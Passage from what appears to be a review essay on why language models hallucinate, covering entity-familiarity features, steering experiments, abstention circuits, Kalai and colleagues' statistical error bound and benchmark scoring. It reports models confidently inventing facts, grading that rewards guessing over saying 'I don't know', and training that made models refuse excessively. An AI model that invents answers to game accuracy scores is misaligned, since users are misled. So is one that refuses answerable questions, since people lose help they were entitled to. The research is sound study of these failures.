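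The claim of a shared cause depends mainly on the scaling experiments, which so far give stronger evidence that H-neurons affect compliance than that they affect factual error. A more decisive test would silence the neurons and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, in tests for invented facts and in tests for false premises. If this reduced both kinds of error without changing the number of right answers, and silencing comparable random neurons did not, that would be good evidence that one mechanism produces both.

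## A familiarity signal and training pressure as shared causes

H-neurons may be a shared cause of several types of error. Two other proposed explanations don't depend on a particular set of neurons. The first is that an internal familiarity signal tends to make a model answer when it recognises a name, even if it lacks the fact. The second is a statistical argument that learning from text makes some errors almost unavoidable, and that the way researchers grade models then rewards guessing.

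### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then analysed the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

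x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where d_j is the fixed direction of feature j, a_j is its activation (zero for most features) and b is a constant.

They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 70% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose those that ranked highest. The top feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

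To test what the features do, they added a large multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally refused only some of 100 questions about unknown entities, but adding the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

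Steering with the unknown-entity feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, these heads extract the entity's attributes, so a signal of unfamiliarity may interfere with recall as well as prompt a refusal.

### A default that recognition switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation built from more interpretable features and traced how those features affect one another on individual prompts.

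When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a group of "can't answer" features is active and the model apologises. These features seem to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress them, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

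The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. For Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, its answer was that it could not confidently name a paper. Some of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

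The account predicts four outcomes:

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the name | Right answer (Jordan's sport) | Invented answer (Karpathy's paper) |
| It doesn't recognise the name | Unnecessary refusal | Refusal (Batkin's sport, Batson's papers) |

The Karpathy example may not belong in the right-hand column, because Lindsey and colleagues don't report whether the model could name one of his papers when asked another way. The model might have had the fact and failed to use it.

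Some of their other results fit the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

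### What familiarity does not explain

The account explains invented biographies of obscure people and made-up papers attributed to famous ones. It may also explain some of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, in which a wrong answer depends on a subject the model has learned about.

A familiarity signal doesn't explain why a model contradicts a document the user supplied. If a passage dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the summary gives 1998, the model presumably recognises the name just as well as when it copies the date correctly. A familiar name might make a model rely more on its memory than on the passage, but these experiments didn't test that. Familiarity also doesn't explain an arithmetic slip or a condition dropped halfway through a word problem.

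Even among factual questions, recognising the subject and answering correctly are partly separate. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that predicted errors on questions the model was willing to answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which tests Polish models and others, reports that accuracy on questions about familiar subjects was poor at 1.5 billion parameters and improved steeply up to 11 billion. It warns against using the familiarity signal to detect errors about familiar subjects.

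A broader mechanism might cover more cases. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on three kinds of unanswerable question: some had no definite answer, some came with a passage that lacked it, and some needed several documents, one of which was missing. Just before the model's first word, they measured

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins a refusal).

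A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. For 27% of the unanswerable questions, Δ was zero or higher. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of attention heads and MLPs, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers push towards answering, and those in later layers counteract this, often too weakly.

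Weakness in the later components doesn't seem to be the whole problem, however, because multiplying their output by as much as 1,000 left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged. The mechanism covers information that a passage lacks, but it doesn't cover a summary that contradicts its source, since declining to answer isn't the right response there.

### Does the model use the feature?

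*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the work on entity features. Che and Li reproduced the original steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. An extreme value at the same token raised the share by 12 points, so much of the published effect probably came from steering the later tokens as well.

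They also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Installation copies a value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity one, and removal does the reverse. The table shows how much of the natural difference in refusals each exchange accounted for. A "direction" here is the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, and it can combine many features.

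| What Che and Li exchanged | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Gemma declined 41 more of the 148 questions about unknown entities than of the matched questions about known ones. Installing the unknown-entity feature produced a net change of only 5 answers, and none of the four single-feature results differed clearly from zero.

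The results for the directions suggest that familiarity matters but no single feature encodes it. Another experiment by Che and Li supports this. Gemma answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, the gain was 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the end of the common name recovered nearly all of the gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

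Other work from 2026 is divided. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) supports the account, reporting that steering a familiarity direction in Gemma 4 12B could raise refusals to 100% for well-known entities or lower them to zero for unknown and invented ones. Che and Li's objection may apply here too, if the steering went beyond the direction's natural range. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found an entity-recognition feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it didn't improve the model's refusals. Disabling 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and lowered right answers from 8% to zero.

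*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) perfectly distinguished real entities from invented ones using the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. But steering the model along the direction between the two groups' average hidden states made it invent more. Many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", sound made up, but the signal probably isn't just a reaction to odd names, because it also separated common real entities from obscure ones.

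A model can evidently detect an unfamiliar name without acting on it. The models in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* gave 2,520 answers about athletes, some of them obscure or invented, and refused only twice. Yet their hidden states clearly distinguished the unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models decline when asked about little-known people, while others always write a confident biography. Unfamiliarity seems to cause refusals only in models that have learned to respond to it that way.

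### Why learning from text produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of what training teaches, starting with base models, which have been trained to imitate text but not to act as assistants. It compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability, so a model that judges badly must also produce errors.

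Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random from E, and the judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it. In a well-trained base model, δ should be small.

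The factor of 2 arises because the test averages the judge's two failure rates, while the errors they imply in the model's output add up. If the judge accepts 10% of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of the model's output. If it rejects 10% of the valid statements, about 10% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest is errors.

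For questions, the ratio is the number of valid responses to a single question divided by the number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. If the judge were wrong on 15% of the test and δ were 0.01, at least 28% of the model's answers would be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the lower bound on errors is simpler. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may get those facts right, but their share estimates how often it will face a birthday it has never seen. If 20 of 100 randomly drawn names appear only once, about 20% of further draws should be new names, and the model can only guess their birthdays.

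The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and two terms that are usually small. The guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and pointed out that the rate should differ between types of fact.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, so the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Facts missing from the training data may also explain few of strong models' errors on well-documented subjects, since the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested encoded nearly all of the facts.

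### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four other widely used benchmarks also gave no credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

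Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 3 points on average.

Experiments confirm that rewards during training affect how often models guess. In *KARL* (2026), models rewarded only for right answers completely stopped declining to answer and hallucinated often. When each wrong answer lost a point, the models declined so often early in training that they didn't recover. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially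 in larger models.

These results show that the proposed cause can have an effect, but not how much it has affected commercial models. Developers can train a model with a different scoring rule from the one a benchmark uses. Guessing also can't start with grading, because base models guess before anyone grades them. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "Pickleball".

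### A shared cause is not a single type

A language model's habit of answering when uncertain could allow errors that arise differently and need different repairs. Similarly, HIV weakens the immune system, and without treatment a patient may develop both thrush, a fungal infection, and shingles, a viral one. Treating the HIV lowers the risk of both, but they are still different diseases, and an antifungal drug won't cure shingles.

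Kalai and colleagues themselves list several sources of error within their framework:

| Source of error | Example | Would looking it up help? |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern to learn | A little-known person's birthday | Yes, if a record exists |
| A model poorly suited to the task | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Probably not |
| A problem too hard to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | No |
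| A question unlike the training data | Whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead | Perhaps |
| False statements in the training data | A conspiracy theory | Yes, in a reliable source |

They note that search may not help with counting letters. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the examples. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. That kind of reasoning would not reveal a stranger's birthday, so the two errors respond to different fixes even though the same inequality covers both.

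The inequality is also too general to show that errors belong in one category. E can be any set of errors, so the bound applies to misspellings as well as to invented birthdays. It predicts few misspellings only because valid spelling is easy to learn.

Pressure to guess explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. It also does little to explain why a model fails to use knowledge it has, because accuracy-based grading would have rewarded the right answer.

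Evidence for separate mechanisms needs the same caution. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some internal features to wrong numbers and others to wrong names. A feature that responds to numbers would be active when a number is wrong, whatever caused the mistake, so the link doesn't establish that the two errors have separate causes.

The internal and statistical accounts are compatible. Ferrando and colleagues took entity features from the base model, and steering them affected refusals in the chat model. A model may therefore learn the familiarity signal from text, while later training determines whether it responds to that signal by declining to answer. If so, rewarding a model for declining should reduce invented facts about unfamiliar people much more than it reduces contradictions of a supplied document. None of these experiments compared these two reductions, so it remains uncertain how many of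 the named error types share this cause.
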